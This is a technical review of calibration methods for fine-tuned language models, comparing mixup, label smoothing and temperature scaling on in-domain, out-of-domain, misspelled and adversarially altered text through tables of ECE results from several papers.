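Label smoothing is the simplest alternative for instruction tuning. In the multilingual study by Huang and colleagues, a smoothing rate of 0.1 lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.1 to 3.2 points after training on OpenHermes, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The 2025 paper on label smoothing found a much smaller benefit for Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. It argues that a small hidden state combined with a large vocabulary already limits how confident a model can become. Model size alone can't determine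 the benefit, however, because the ECE of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 fell from 31.7 to 4.4 points in the multilingual study, a larger improvement than that of Llama-3.1-8B.

Another option is to keep the model's predictions close to those it made early in fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on SciQ rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% late in training, while ECE rose from 2.8 to 6.3 points. Their method penalises the model for moving away from its early predictions, and it reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge to 3.6 points. Stopping training earlier would take no extra work and is worth trying first.

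Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA replaces LoRA's fixed matrices with a probability distribution over matrices. To answer a question, it draws several sets of matrices and averages their predictions, which lowers confidence where the predictions disagree. On a small set of WinoGrande questions, which ask what a pronoun-like blank refers to, it cut Llama-2-7B's ECE from 30.8 to 4.9 points, while temperature scaling cut it to 12.8. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better, with an ECE of 4.6 points compared with 9.2 for Bayesian-LoRA. Drawing four sets takes about 2.8 times as much computation per answer, whereas temperature scaling adds almost none.

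## Comparing with temperature scaling on familiar and out-of-domain text

A developer who plans to use temperature scaling needs to know whether mixup still helps after scaling. Few papers on text test this. Most compare a mixup model with an unscaled baseline trained without mixup, and some apply temperature scaling only to the baseline.

### A fair comparison

A comparison that treats both models alike has five steps:

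1. Set aside two groups of labelled texts from the training domain, one for choosing settings such as α and one for fitting T.
2. Train the ordinary model and the mixup model with the same random seeds and the same amount of tuning.
3. Fit a separate T for each trained model, using hard labels and log loss.
4. Apply that T unchanged to every test set, including the out-of-domain ones.
5. For each test set, report accuracy, ECE before and after scaling, and the signed gap (accuracy minus average confidence).

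The ECE after temperature scaling determines whether mixup improves on ordinary training. If scaling lowers an ordinary model's ECE from 6 points to 1 and a mixup model's from 3 to 2, the mixup model has the lower ECE before scaling but the higher one after. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), an image paper, reports both values, with the scaled ECE in brackets after the unscaled one. For one network trained with mixup on CIFAR-100, ECE is 8.68 points before scaling and 2.14 after.

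The signed gap matters most on out-of-domain text, where two errors can cancel. Suppose a mixup model is 90% accurate but only 84% confident on familiar text. In a new domain, its accuracy and confidence both drop to 80%, so it seems calibrated there. Fitting T on familiar text raises its confidence to 90% on that text and perhaps to 87% in the new domain, where it is then 7 points overconfident. Before the fit, the model's general underconfidence had happened to offset its overconfidence on the harder text.

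Very small ECE values are also hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Accuracy in each bin differs a little from confidence by chance, and ECE uses absolute values, so these differences don't cancel. The SNLI test set in the experiments below has 4,923 texts. If 80% of a perfectly calibrated model's predictions on it fall in the top bin, where 96% are right, and the rest are spread evenly over six lower bins, where two thirds are right, its expected ECE is about 0.8 points. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this bias, so the difference between an ECE of 0.8 and one of 1.1 points on a test set of this size isn't evidence of better calibration.

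### Topic classification

Kong and colleagues tested their manifold method on BERT with three collections of text: 20 Newsgroups, scientific articles from Web of Science in 134 fields, and questions from Yahoo in 10 topics. Each collection also has a smaller version that leaves some classes out of training. "Mixup" here means mixing word embeddings, and "hidden-state mixup" means mixing the features from the last layer. The entropy penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability on real training texts. The values are ECE in points, averaged over five seeds:

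| Method | News, 15 | News, 20 | Science, 100 | Science, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 | 9.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 | 5.0 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 | 4.5 |
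| Mixup | 5.98 | 9.02 | 4.72 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 5.18 | 5.6 |
| Hidden-state mixup | 5.04 | 7.78 | 6.48 | 6.68 | 7.01 | 6.07 | 6.5 |
| Manifold method | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 | 3.5 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than ordinary mixup on four of the six datasets and than hidden-state mixup on five. Every method's accuracy was within half a point of ordinary BERT's, so ordinary mixup was a slightly worse alternative to temperature scaling. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty, which involve no mixing, also did better than mixup on average.

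The manifold method had a lower ECE than temperature-scaled BERT on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Kong and colleagues tuned only the competing methods for each dataset, so tuning doesn't explain this lead.

However, temperature scaling left an unusually large error on these datasets. On 20 Newsgroups the error was 8.17 points, even though the development set had 2,263 texts. The training and test sets are the same sizes as in the standard version of this collection, where the test posts are more recent than the training posts. The development posts probably come from the earlier period, so BERT would be more accurate on them than on the test posts, and a T that suits them would be too low for the test posts. If so, even the "familiar" text in this test is slightly out of domain, and the manifold method may handle the change better.

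That explanation doesn't obviously apply to Yahoo, where 4 to 5 points of error remained despite 4,000 to 5,000 development texts. The fitting procedure may have stopped early. The paper doesn't give the fitted temperatures or signed gaps, which would show whether a higher T could have removed the remaining error.

Kong and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to ordinary BERT, not to the mixup models or their own. Their results can therefore show that the manifold method beats temperature scaling, but not how well the two work together. Testing them together is easy because it needs no new training.

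### Unseen classes

The same experiments measured how well low confidence picks out texts from unseen classes. The score is NBAUCC with a threshold limit of 0.5, and higher is better:

| Training classes | Unseen texts | Ordinary BERT | Temperature scaling | Entropy penalty | Mixup | Manifold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 15 | Other newsgroups | 2.66 | 6.62 | 8.78 | 5.86 | 9.69 |
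| News, 20 | Film reviews (SST-2) | 21.65 | 32.64 | 47.00 | 31.84 | 63.92 |
| Science, 100 | Other fields | 23.12 | 28.12 | 27.73 | 26.77 | 35.60 |
| Science, 134 | News articles | 49.84 | 53.32 | 56.67 | 58.02 | 71.13 |
| Yahoo, 8 | Other topics | 8.35 | 11.55 | 13.78 | 11.62 | 14.94 |
| Yahoo, 10 | Yelp reviews | 13.88 | 20.27 | 23.47 | 19.84 | 29.40 |

Kong and colleagues claim in their introduction that temperature scaling cannot improve calibration on out-of-domain text, but temperature scaling raised BERT's score on all six datasets. Plain mixup did about as well, averaging 25.7 to temperature scaling's 25.4.

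The manifold method did best in every case. It won most clearly on film reviews, where the next best method was the entropy penalty at 47.00. The penalty improved on temperature scaling by almost half as much as the manifold method did, without creating any artificial samples.

Part of the remaining advantage may come from generally lower confidence, which improves this score. Raising the threshold limit to 1 reduced the manifold method's lead over temperature scaling from 31 to 16 points on film reviews and from 3.4 to 1.4 on the two Yahoo topics left out of training. The method still came first on all six datasets, which suggests that it also separates familiar from unseen text better.

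### When a temperature doesn't transfer

Temperature scaling has more trouble when the classes stay the same but the source of the text changes. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, QQP and SWAG and tested them on the matching out-of-domain sets, MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. They fitted T on in-domain development texts and used it on both test sets. They also searched for the T that each out-of-domain set would have needed:

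| Trained on | Out-of-domain set | BERT, in-domain T | BERT, T needed | RoBERTa, in-domain T | RoBERTa, T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| QQP | TwitterPPDB | 1.34 | 2.91 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| SWAG | HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

On MNLI, the two temperatures were close, and the in-domain T cut BERT's ECE from 7.03 to 3.61 points. On HellaSWAG, the in-domain T raised ECE slightly, from 12.62 to 12.83 points. BERT's confidence was about right on SWAG, so the T fitted there was close to 1. HellaSWAG's examples exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models, and BERT chose the right sentence only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

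TwitterPPDB lies in between. Suppose a two-class model's logits differ by 4, giving a confidence of 98%. The in-domain T of 1.34 lowers this to 95%, but the T of 2.91 needed for TwitterPPDB would lower it to 80%. The in-domain correction is therefore in the right direction but far too small, and BERT's ECE on TwitterPPDB fell only from 8.51 to 7.15.

(The T of 0.99 on SWAG is probably an average. BERT's ECE there fell from 2.49 to 0.85 points, which a single T so close to 1 could hardly achieve, so some of the five runs probably needed a higher temperature and others a lower one.)

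Desai and Durrett found that label smoothing helped where temperature scaling failed, lowering RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 points. But it raised ECE on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. This is the cancellation described above, where a model that is underconfident on familiar text happens to be well calibrated on a harder domain. Fitting a temperature should have corrected the underconfidence on SWAG, but ECE rose further to 11.40. This is odd because the temperature was fitted on 10,004 examples from the same source. Perhaps the fitting used smoothed labels, which would keep the model underconfident.

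### Plain and guided mixup after scaling

Park and Caragea used the same six test sets to compare their guided mixup, which picks partners by AUM and saliency, with plain mixup of embeddings and with hidden-state mixup of the last-layer features. All used α = 0.4. Their paper is the most direct test of mixup on text because it reports every method with and without temperature scaling. Each cell gives BERT's ECE before and after scaling:

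| Test set | Ordinary | Plain mixup | Hidden-state mixup | Guided mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.73 → 3.18 | 3.17 → 1.77 | 1.29 → 0.77 |
| QQP | 2.71 → 0.97 | 9.04 → 3.36 | 8.55 → 6.11 | 2.05 → 1.02 |
| SWAG | 2.49 → 0.85 | 7.08 → 2.08 | 5.18 → 1.09 | 2.01 → 0.81 |
| MNLI | 7.09 → 3.61 | 19.51 → 3.56 | 12.92 → 2.34 | 2.73 → 3.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 → 7.15 | 11.70 → 5.03 | 12.10 → 7.98 | 5.69 → 3.16 |
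| HellaSWAG | 12.62 → 12.83 | 10.93 → 4.24 | 9.82 → 5.12 | 5.49 → 4.11 |

Without temperature scaling, plain mixup made BERT's calibration much worse on every test set except HellaSWAG. Scaling corrected most of this, but plain mixup was still worse calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on all three familiar test sets. Guided mixup with scaling did about as well on those sets as ordinary fine-tuning with scaling. Both had calibration errors near what a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, so no method could have improved much on temperature scaling there.

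The ranking of the methods changes on out-of-domain text. After temperature scaling, the average ECE on the three out-of-domain sets was 7.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.3 for plain mixup and 3.6 for guided mixup. Nearly all of plain mixup's improvement came from HellaSWAG and TwitterPPDB, the two sets where a temperature fitted on in-domain data fails. Choosing mixup partners carefully helped little on HellaSWAG, where the ECE was 4.24 for plain mixup and 4.11 for guided mixup.

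RoBERTa's results after scaling differ in several ways:

| Test set | Ordinary | Plain mixup | Hidden-state mixup | Guided mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.84 | 4.51 | 4.56 | 0.63 |
| QQP | 0.88 | 1.64 | 5.05 | 1.41 |
| SWAG | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| MNLI | 1.46 | 5.65 | 7.65 | 1.18 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.86 | 5.41 | 8.76 | 1.89 |
| HellaSWAG | 11.22 | 3.90 | 3.43 | 2.08 |

Plain mixup matched ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI with BERT but was four points worse with RoBERTa. Guided mixup also had a larger lead over plain mixup with RoBERTa, with an out-of-domain average of 1.7 points compared with 5.0. Its ECE on HellaSWAG was close to label smoothing's 2.14, but guided mixup remained well calibrated on SWAG and label smoothing did not. This difference is the best evidence that informed mixup does more than lower confidence everywhere.

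The baseline weakens this evidence because Park and Caragea did not train the ordinary models themselves. They copied the unscaled results from Desai and Durrett, and the scaled results are also identical in the two papers. Desai and Durrett also used a learning rate of 0.00002 for BERT and 0.00001 for RoBERTa, while Park and Caragea list 0.00001 for BERT and 0.00002 for RoBERTa. This may be an error in their paper, but if not, the models being compared differ in learning rate as well as in mixing.

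The paper also leaves unclear which texts were used to fit T for the out-of-domain sets, mentioning only "development datasets". If the mixup models' temperatures were fitted on HellaSWAG's own development texts, those models received a correction that the copied baseline did not. Ordinary BERT would have used a T near 1 where HellaSWAG needed 3.61, and much of the difference between 12.83 and 4.24 could disappear if T were fitted on the same texts for both. If T came from SWAG for every model, the improvement is real. Anyone rerunning the experiment should settle this first, because the case for mixup over temperature scaling depends largely on these two test sets.

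Plain mixup's calibration errors are also strange because they suggest overconfidence, which soft labels should reduce. On SNLI, BERT with plain mixup was 88.8% accurate with an ECE of 7.73 points, so its average confidence was at least 81%. On MNLI, it was 69.2% accurate with an ECE of 19.51 points. If that error came mainly from underconfidence, its average confidence on MNLI would have been about 50%, an implausible drop from SNLI. Overconfidence fits better, with average confidence at about 96% on SNLI and 89% on MNLI. Soft labels did reduce overconfidence in the image experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, so something else, such as the training settings, probably affected the results here.

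Some of the fitted temperatures look poor. After scaling, hidden-state mixup with BERT still had an ECE of 6.11 points on QQP, even though the development set has 20,216 question pairs. With RoBERTa, scaling raised hidden-state mixup's ECE on QQP from 3.54 to 5.05. A better fit might narrow mixup's disadvantage on familiar text.

Plain mixup also lowered accuracy. BERT's fell from 79.4% to 75.0% on SWAG and from 73.5% to 69.2% on MNLI, while guided mixup stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all six sets. This loss of accuracy would make plain mixup a poor choice for these tasks even if its advantage on HellaSWAG were confirmed.

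### Independent tests of mixup

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, trained BERT and RoBERTa with mixup of sentence vectors and ran their own baselines. They used question types (TREC), film reviews (SST-2) and 20 Newsgroups, with either all the training texts or a tenth of them. Each cell gives the ECE of the ordinary model and then that of the mixup model:

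| Model and training texts | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 10% | 4.43, 2.76 | 9.49, 7.20 | 10.90, 9.04 |
| BERT, all | 2.44, 1.30 | 5.19, 5.89 | 9.98, 8.92 |
| RoBERTa, 10% | 4.08, 2.23 | 7.42, 6.46 | 11.37, 11.22 |
| RoBERTa, all | 2.41, 1.55 | 4.13, 3.61 | 9.51, 8.72 |

Mixup lowered ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which confirms that it can help unscaled models on familiar text. Average ECE fell only from 6.8 to 5.7. On 20 Newsgroups with all the training texts, mixup lowered BERT's ECE by 1.1 points. Temperature scaling lowered it by 3.4 points in Kong and colleagues' experiment, which used the same split sizes. Kim and colleagues chose α by accuracy, so choosing it by ECE might have lowered ECE more.

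They didn't test temperature scaling, but they did test Brier loss, an even simpler change to training that replaces log loss with the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Unlike log loss, it never penalizes a confident mistake enormously. Its ECE averaged 4.9 points and was lower than mixup's in 8 of the 12 comparisons, though accuracy fell slightly in some cases.

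Kim and colleagues also combined mixup with Brier loss, an entropy penalty and an ensemble. With a tenth of the newsgroup posts, the full combination cut RoBERTa's ECE from 11.4 to 2.0 points. But on TREC, adding the ensemble to the other three raised ECE from 2.2 to 3.2 points with a tenth of the data and from 2.0 to 2.8 with all of it. The model had little overconfidence left to correct on TREC, so this looks like the problem Wen and colleagues found with images, where averaging underconfident models produces an even more underconfident ensemble.

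He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, include guided mixup in their comparison, but they copied its results from Park and Caragea rather than replicating them. Their new run of the ordinary RoBERTa baseline is more useful. Its ECE on HellaSWAG was 8.8 points, whereas Desai and Durrett had reported 11.9. The two runs differed mainly in the learning-rate schedule and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Routine choices can therefore change out-of-domain ECE by three points, which is more than the improvement reported for many methods.

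Their own method keeps the model practising its original task. During fine-tuning, RoBERTa also fills in hidden words in ordinary text, and the training rewards it for giving the same probabilities as the original pretrained model. The best version for HellaSWAG added label smoothing. Here are its unscaled ECE values beside those for guided mixup, also with label smoothing:

| Test set | Ordinary, new run | Guided mixup, copied | Fill-in-the-word training |
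|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.21 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| QQP | 2.44 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| SWAG | 1.38 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| MNLI | 4.06 | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| TwitterPPDB | 10.09 | 3.96 | 2.21 |
| HellaSWAG | 8.80 | 1.86 | 1.62 |

Each method does better on three sets. But He and colleagues chose their settings using out-of-domain validation data, which a developer wouldn't have for a new domain. Their training also took 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, about as long as guided mixup takes with its additional run.

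In their paper, they also gave Wikipedia passages to a model trained on Quora question pairs. Neither "paraphrase" nor "not a paraphrase" makes sense for these passages, yet after three epochs the model's average confidence on them was nearly 100%, higher than on either real test set. Temperature scaling can't fix this without also making the model far less confident on the questions it answers well.

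### Larger shifts and newer models

Temperature scaling also fails under more extreme shifts, though the available tests don't include mixup. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, a generative model, on MNLI. Temperature scaling cut its ECE on MNLI from 8.35 to 2.75 points. After scaling, ECE was still 28.93 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make models fail if they rely on shared words, and 44.17 points on ANLI, where people wrote examples to fool language models. The scaled model was 31% accurate on ANLI but 75% confident.

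Label smoothing did little better there, with errors of 26.80 points on HANS and 47.21 on ANLI. Its success on HellaSWAG therefore doesn't generalise to every hard domain. There is no reason to assume that mixup's would, because a method that lowers confidence by a few points can't correct an error of 40.

Temperature scaling has had mixed results on recent large language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* found that scaling had the lowest ECE on most of four models when the questions came from the same domain as the fitting data. On out-of-domain questions, scaling raised the ECE of a LLaMA model from 17.8 to 25.1 points. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a temperature chosen on validation data usually does not improve calibration out of domain. In contrast, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that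 scaling helped Qwen2.5 and Mistral out of domain but made no significant difference to Llama 3.1.

A temperature below 1 could explain how scaling worsens calibration. If a model is underconfident on the fitting data, T sharpens its probabilities, making it more overconfident wherever its accuracy is lower. Then Mattei and Loureiro's rule of never letting T fall below 1 would help on the new domain, though not on familiar text.

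None of these papers compares scaled mixup models with scaled ordinary models, so Park and Caragea's results remain the main evidence on out-of-domain text.

### Which method to use

The choice depends on which labelled texts are available and what the classifier will receive:

| Labelled texts for fitting T | Incoming text | Method |
|---|---|---|
| From the training domain | Same domain | Ordinary fine-tuning with temperature scaling |
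| None to spare | Same domain | Brier loss, label smoothing or mild mixup |
| From the new domain | New domain, same classes | Ordinary fine-tuning, with T fitted on the new domain |
| Only from the training domain | New domain, same classes | Guided mixup with temperature scaling, after a trial on another domain |
| From the training classes | Unseen classes possible | Off-manifold term or entropy penalty, with temperature scaling |

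For familiar text with enough held-out labels, mixup is worth adding only if it raises accuracy. The mixup model then needs its own temperature, because the one fitted to the model trained without mixup won't be right for it.

Temperature scaling can sometimes be used even with a small dataset. One can split the training set into five parts, train five models that each leave out a different part, and fit one T to all the predictions on left-out texts. A final model then trains on the full set and uses this T, so every text helps both to fit T and to train the final model. The T may be slightly off because the final model has more data than the other five, and the procedure takes about five times as much training. With a few hundred texts, this is still little compute, and it avoids guessing α.

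Labelling some texts from the new domain is usually better than changing the training method, because it solves the problem shown in the table of temperatures. The number needed is modest. If accuracy is about 80%, the standard error of its estimate is 4 points with 100 labelled texts and 2 points with 400. The fitted model's average confidence will be off by a similar amount, so 100 labels would be enough to reduce an error of 12 points but too few to correct one of 3.

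If the new domain has no labelled data, one can test the methods on a related domain that does. For a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews that will soon receive hotel reviews, the test could use labelled restaurant reviews. One trains the ordinary and mixup models on film reviews, fits T for each on held-out film reviews, and compares them on restaurant reviews. Guided mixup is worth the extra work only if it does better on the restaurant reviews. The comparison should also include label smoothing, with T fitted on hard labels, to check whether mixing does more than lower confidence.

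If unseen classes are also likely, the test should include them, for example by adding a restaurant's tax return to the restaurant reviews. A training method has failed if it lowers the model's confidence on the tax return only by making the model underconfident on all the reviews too.

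## Testing on perturbed text

The strongest results for guided mixup come from tests on new domains, and they don't show how it would do on misspelled text. A new domain can change the subject, vocabulary and difficulty at once, while a typo changes only the spelling of a word. People still read "The plot was terirble" as a negative review, so the label stays the same, but a language model may split the unfamiliar spelling into several short tokens and miss the word that determines the label.

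Confidence on perturbed text should still match accuracy. A method that lowers confidence on all unusual text could therefore be well calibrated on HellaSWAG, where BERT was usually wrong, but underconfident on reviews typed in lower case, where the model may be right as often as on the original reviews.

### One temperature for several kinds of text

Here is an example with invented numbers. A two-class model gives every text of the same kind the same logit difference, and a developer fits T on clean text:

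| Text | Accuracy | Logit difference | Unscaled confidence | Confidence at T = 2.0 | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 4.4 | 99% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Misspelled | 75% | 3.6 | 97% | 86% | 3.3 |
| Lower case | 90% | 2.4 | 92% | 77% | 1.1 |

The temperature T is exactly right for clean text, but it leaves the model 11 points overconfident on misspelled text and 13 points underconfident on lower-case text. A higher T would reduce the first error and increase the second.

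Unlike text from a new domain, perturbed text needs no new labelling. A developer can misspell the held-out texts automatically, keep their labels and fit T on a mixture of clean and misspelled texts. With equal numbers of each, the best T in this example is about 2.5, which gives a confidence of 85% on clean text and 81% on misspelled text. Both still differ from the accuracy by 5 or 6 points. Mixup would improve on this if it made the network's logits shrink by the right amount as the spelling gets worse, which no single temperature can do.

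### Comparing artificial samples with real word changes

Off-manifold training could make the problem worse, because it trains the model to give nearly uniform outputs for points close to real texts, and a misspelled text is also close to a real one. Kong and colleagues saw underconfidence on ordinary text when the off-manifold radius was too small, but they didn't test typos.

The size of Kong and colleagues' changes gives some idea of the risk. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports that BERT's token vectors have an average length of 1.41, or 1.18 after subtracting the component they all share. The vectors of two unrelated tokens should then be about 1.7 apart (√2 × 1.18). The table compares this distance with the largest changes that fit in the default boxes of Kong and colleagues, who cut newsgroup posts off at 150 tokens.

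| Change to the input | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| On-manifold sample, one token | up to 0.003 |
| Off-manifold sample, one token | up to 0.03 |
| Off-manifold sample, all 150 tokens together | up to 0.34 |
| One token replaced by an unrelated one | about 1.7 |

Even when the off-manifold sample shifts every token in a long post, the total change is only about a fifth of the change from swapping one word.

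Similar words lie closer together than unrelated ones, but still far outside the boxes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. It defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate, which is also how Kong and colleagues define their radii. The median was 0.106, about 100 times the off-manifold radius and 1,000 times the on-manifold radius. Even the closest pair was 0.030 apart, about 30 times the off-manifold radius. BERT-tiny's vectors may differ in scale from those of the larger BERT that Kong and colleagues used, but these gaps are wide enough to allow for a large difference.

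Neither kind of artificial sample therefore resembles a real word change. The off-manifold term doesn't directly train the model to be less confident on typos, and the on-manifold term doesn't train it to classify them correctly. Making the boxes larger would not clearly solve this. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) points out that a ball of fixed radius around a word's vector often fits the pattern of real substitutions poorly. An off-manifold box wide enough to reach from "film" to "movie" could train the model to be less confident on a harmless synonym.

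An adversarial step can change the output far more than its length suggests, so distance doesn't settle the question. Training on tiny changes to newsgroup posts also lowered confidence on film reviews, so it could lower confidence on misspelled newsgroup posts, where low confidence would often be unwarranted.

Virtual adversarial training, which Kong and colleagues also tested, makes the opposite assumption, that small changes to the input embeddings leave the label unchanged. It therefore trains the model to give nearly the same output after such changes. On clean text, its ECE averaged 8.9 points over the six datasets, compared with 9.2 for ordinary BERT, so it hardly improved calibration. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that adversarial training in general reduces the worst loss near each example but does not explicitly enforce calibration there.

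### Noisy images

Thulasidasan and colleagues compared mixup with temperature scaling on perturbed images. They trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with and without mixup, and made a temperature-scaled copy of the ordinary network. They then moved test images further and further in random directions:

noisy image = image + μ · direction

As μ grew, the mixup network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's, and its confidence fell gradually with its accuracy. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first but rose again as the images became noisier, which makes a confidence threshold unreliable. The temperature-scaled copy's confidence fell quickly, even at μ = 0.01, where the image was still largely intact. At μ = 100, the mixup network was right about 25% of the time, while the other two did no better than guessing (10%).

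The result at μ = 0.01 may reflect the fitted temperature more than the noise. If the direction has a length of 1, as the paper's notation suggests, this noise changes each of the 27,648 values in an STL-10 image by about 0.00006. One brightness step in an ordinary digital image is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change this small should barely affect the logits, so the scaled network was probably already underconfident on clean images. The gradual decline in mixup's confidence is the more useful finding, but it comes from plots for one network and one dataset, without ECE values. The mixup network also had no fitted temperature of its own.

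Mixup does worse in newer image results. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a mixup network had an ECE of 14.0 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 12.4 on corrupted ones, with accuracies of 95.6% and 79.3%. At 95.6% accuracy, overconfidence can't account for most of a 14-point error. If underconfidence explains both errors, average confidence fell from about 82% to 67%, nearly as far as accuracy. In that case, a temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, might correct much of the error on both sets.

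### Typos in text

No one seems to have published the ECE of a mixup-trained language model on misspelled, reworded or attacked text. The studies that measured calibration on such text used other training methods, and the main study of mixup under attack measured only accuracy.

In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned BERT on 500 film reviews from SST-2 after randomly swapping 5% of the characters. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.6%, and ECE rose from 6.2 to 13.3 points. If overconfidence explains the calibration error in both cases, average confidence fell only from about 98% to 95%, less than a third as far as accuracy.

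Temperature scaling might have removed much of that error, but Hossain and colleagues didn't include it in this test. If the model is equally confident about every review of the same kind, a temperature of about 1.6 would calibrate it on the clean reviews and lower its confidence on the misspelled ones from 95% to 86%. By this rough estimate, the gap would be about 4 points instead of 13.

Their own method, UAT-LITE, shows that good calibration on clean text is not enough. It runs the model several times with random parts switched off and gives less weight to words whose vectors vary between runs. This lowered ECE on clean reviews from 6.2 to 5.5 points, but ECE on misspelled reviews was 13.2 points, practically the same as without the method. The experiment was run only once, so the difference on clean reviews may be noise too.

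*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports a more varied test of five models that return probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. With typos in 20% of the longer words in SNLI sentence pairs, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) lost 10 points of accuracy and changed 17% of its answers. Its ECE rose by 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 9, so the test had too few texts to show whether calibration got worse. Larger models changed 5% to 8% of their answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed ECE by less than 5 points in every model.

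In the same audit, typos hurt calibration less than the misleading sentence pairs in HANS did. The smallest model's ECE was 3.7 points on clean SNLI pairs and 21.3 on clean HANS pairs. A method may therefore succeed on hard new datasets by correcting a much larger error than typos cause, and the same correction could be too large for text with a few typos.

The confidence a model states in words is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that these attacks raised GPT-4's ECE in most cases.

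### Mixup under attack

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, tested mixup against PWWS and TextFooler, two programs that replace words with synonyms until the model's prediction changes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three alternatives: mixup of hidden states, training on attacked texts with their original labels, and mixup of both original and attacked texts. These are accuracies under attack, with TMix as the form of mixup:

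| Model, dataset and attack | Ordinary | Mixup | Attacked texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.8% | 21.2% | 27.2% | 38.8% |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 24.2% | 43.2% | 25.8% | 51.0% |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.6% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 6.4% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| RoBERTa, AG News, PWWS | 47.5% | 45.7% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

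Mixup alone raised accuracy under attack in 16 of 20 comparisons, including those for a second version that mixes only one summary vector per text. Three of the four exceptions were on AG News, the only dataset with more than two classes. Mixing original and attacked texts did best in every setting, and accuracy on clean text stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

These gains don't show whether calibration improved, because mixup also changes the model's confidence, and Si and colleagues didn't report by how much. A BERT model that classifies 21% of attacked reviews correctly instead of 15% could still be badly overconfident.

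Calibration is also harder to interpret under attack than with random typos. The attack stops when the prediction changes, which in a two-class task happens as soon as the wrong class passes 50%. Low confidence on the final texts may therefore result from this stopping rule rather than from the model detecting the changes to the text. ECE on attacked texts depends partly on the rule and is weak evidence of calibration on ordinary misspellings.

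Researchers have to run attacks separately on each trained model. Si and colleagues attacked one BERT model on SST-2 with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 5.7%. An identical model trained with another random seed classified 45.4% of the same altered texts correctly, but only 3.5% of the texts altered in a new attack aimed at it. Anyone who tested a mixup model on the first set of altered texts could have mistaken the effect of a different seed for a large benefit of mixup.

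### Checking that the labels survive

Random typos rarely change a text's correct label unless they alter words like "not", but replacing whole words is more likely to change it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) applied character-level changes to all test texts, but reviewed the output of three word-level methods and removed texts whose meaning had changed. Labels are especially doubtful after strong attacks. PWWS replaced an average of 60% of the words in IMDB reviews to defeat one of Si and colleagues' mixup models, and some of those reviews probably lost their original meaning.

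Automatic filters can remove many bad substitutions. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) accepts a replacement only if it is in a synonym dictionary, has the same part of speech as the original word, and keeps the similarity of the surrounding 15 words, measured by a sentence encoder, at 0.7 or higher. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had people rate 400 replaced words in context. Replacements with higher similarity scores were more likely to count as valid, so the filters are useful but don't guarantee that a replacement is valid.

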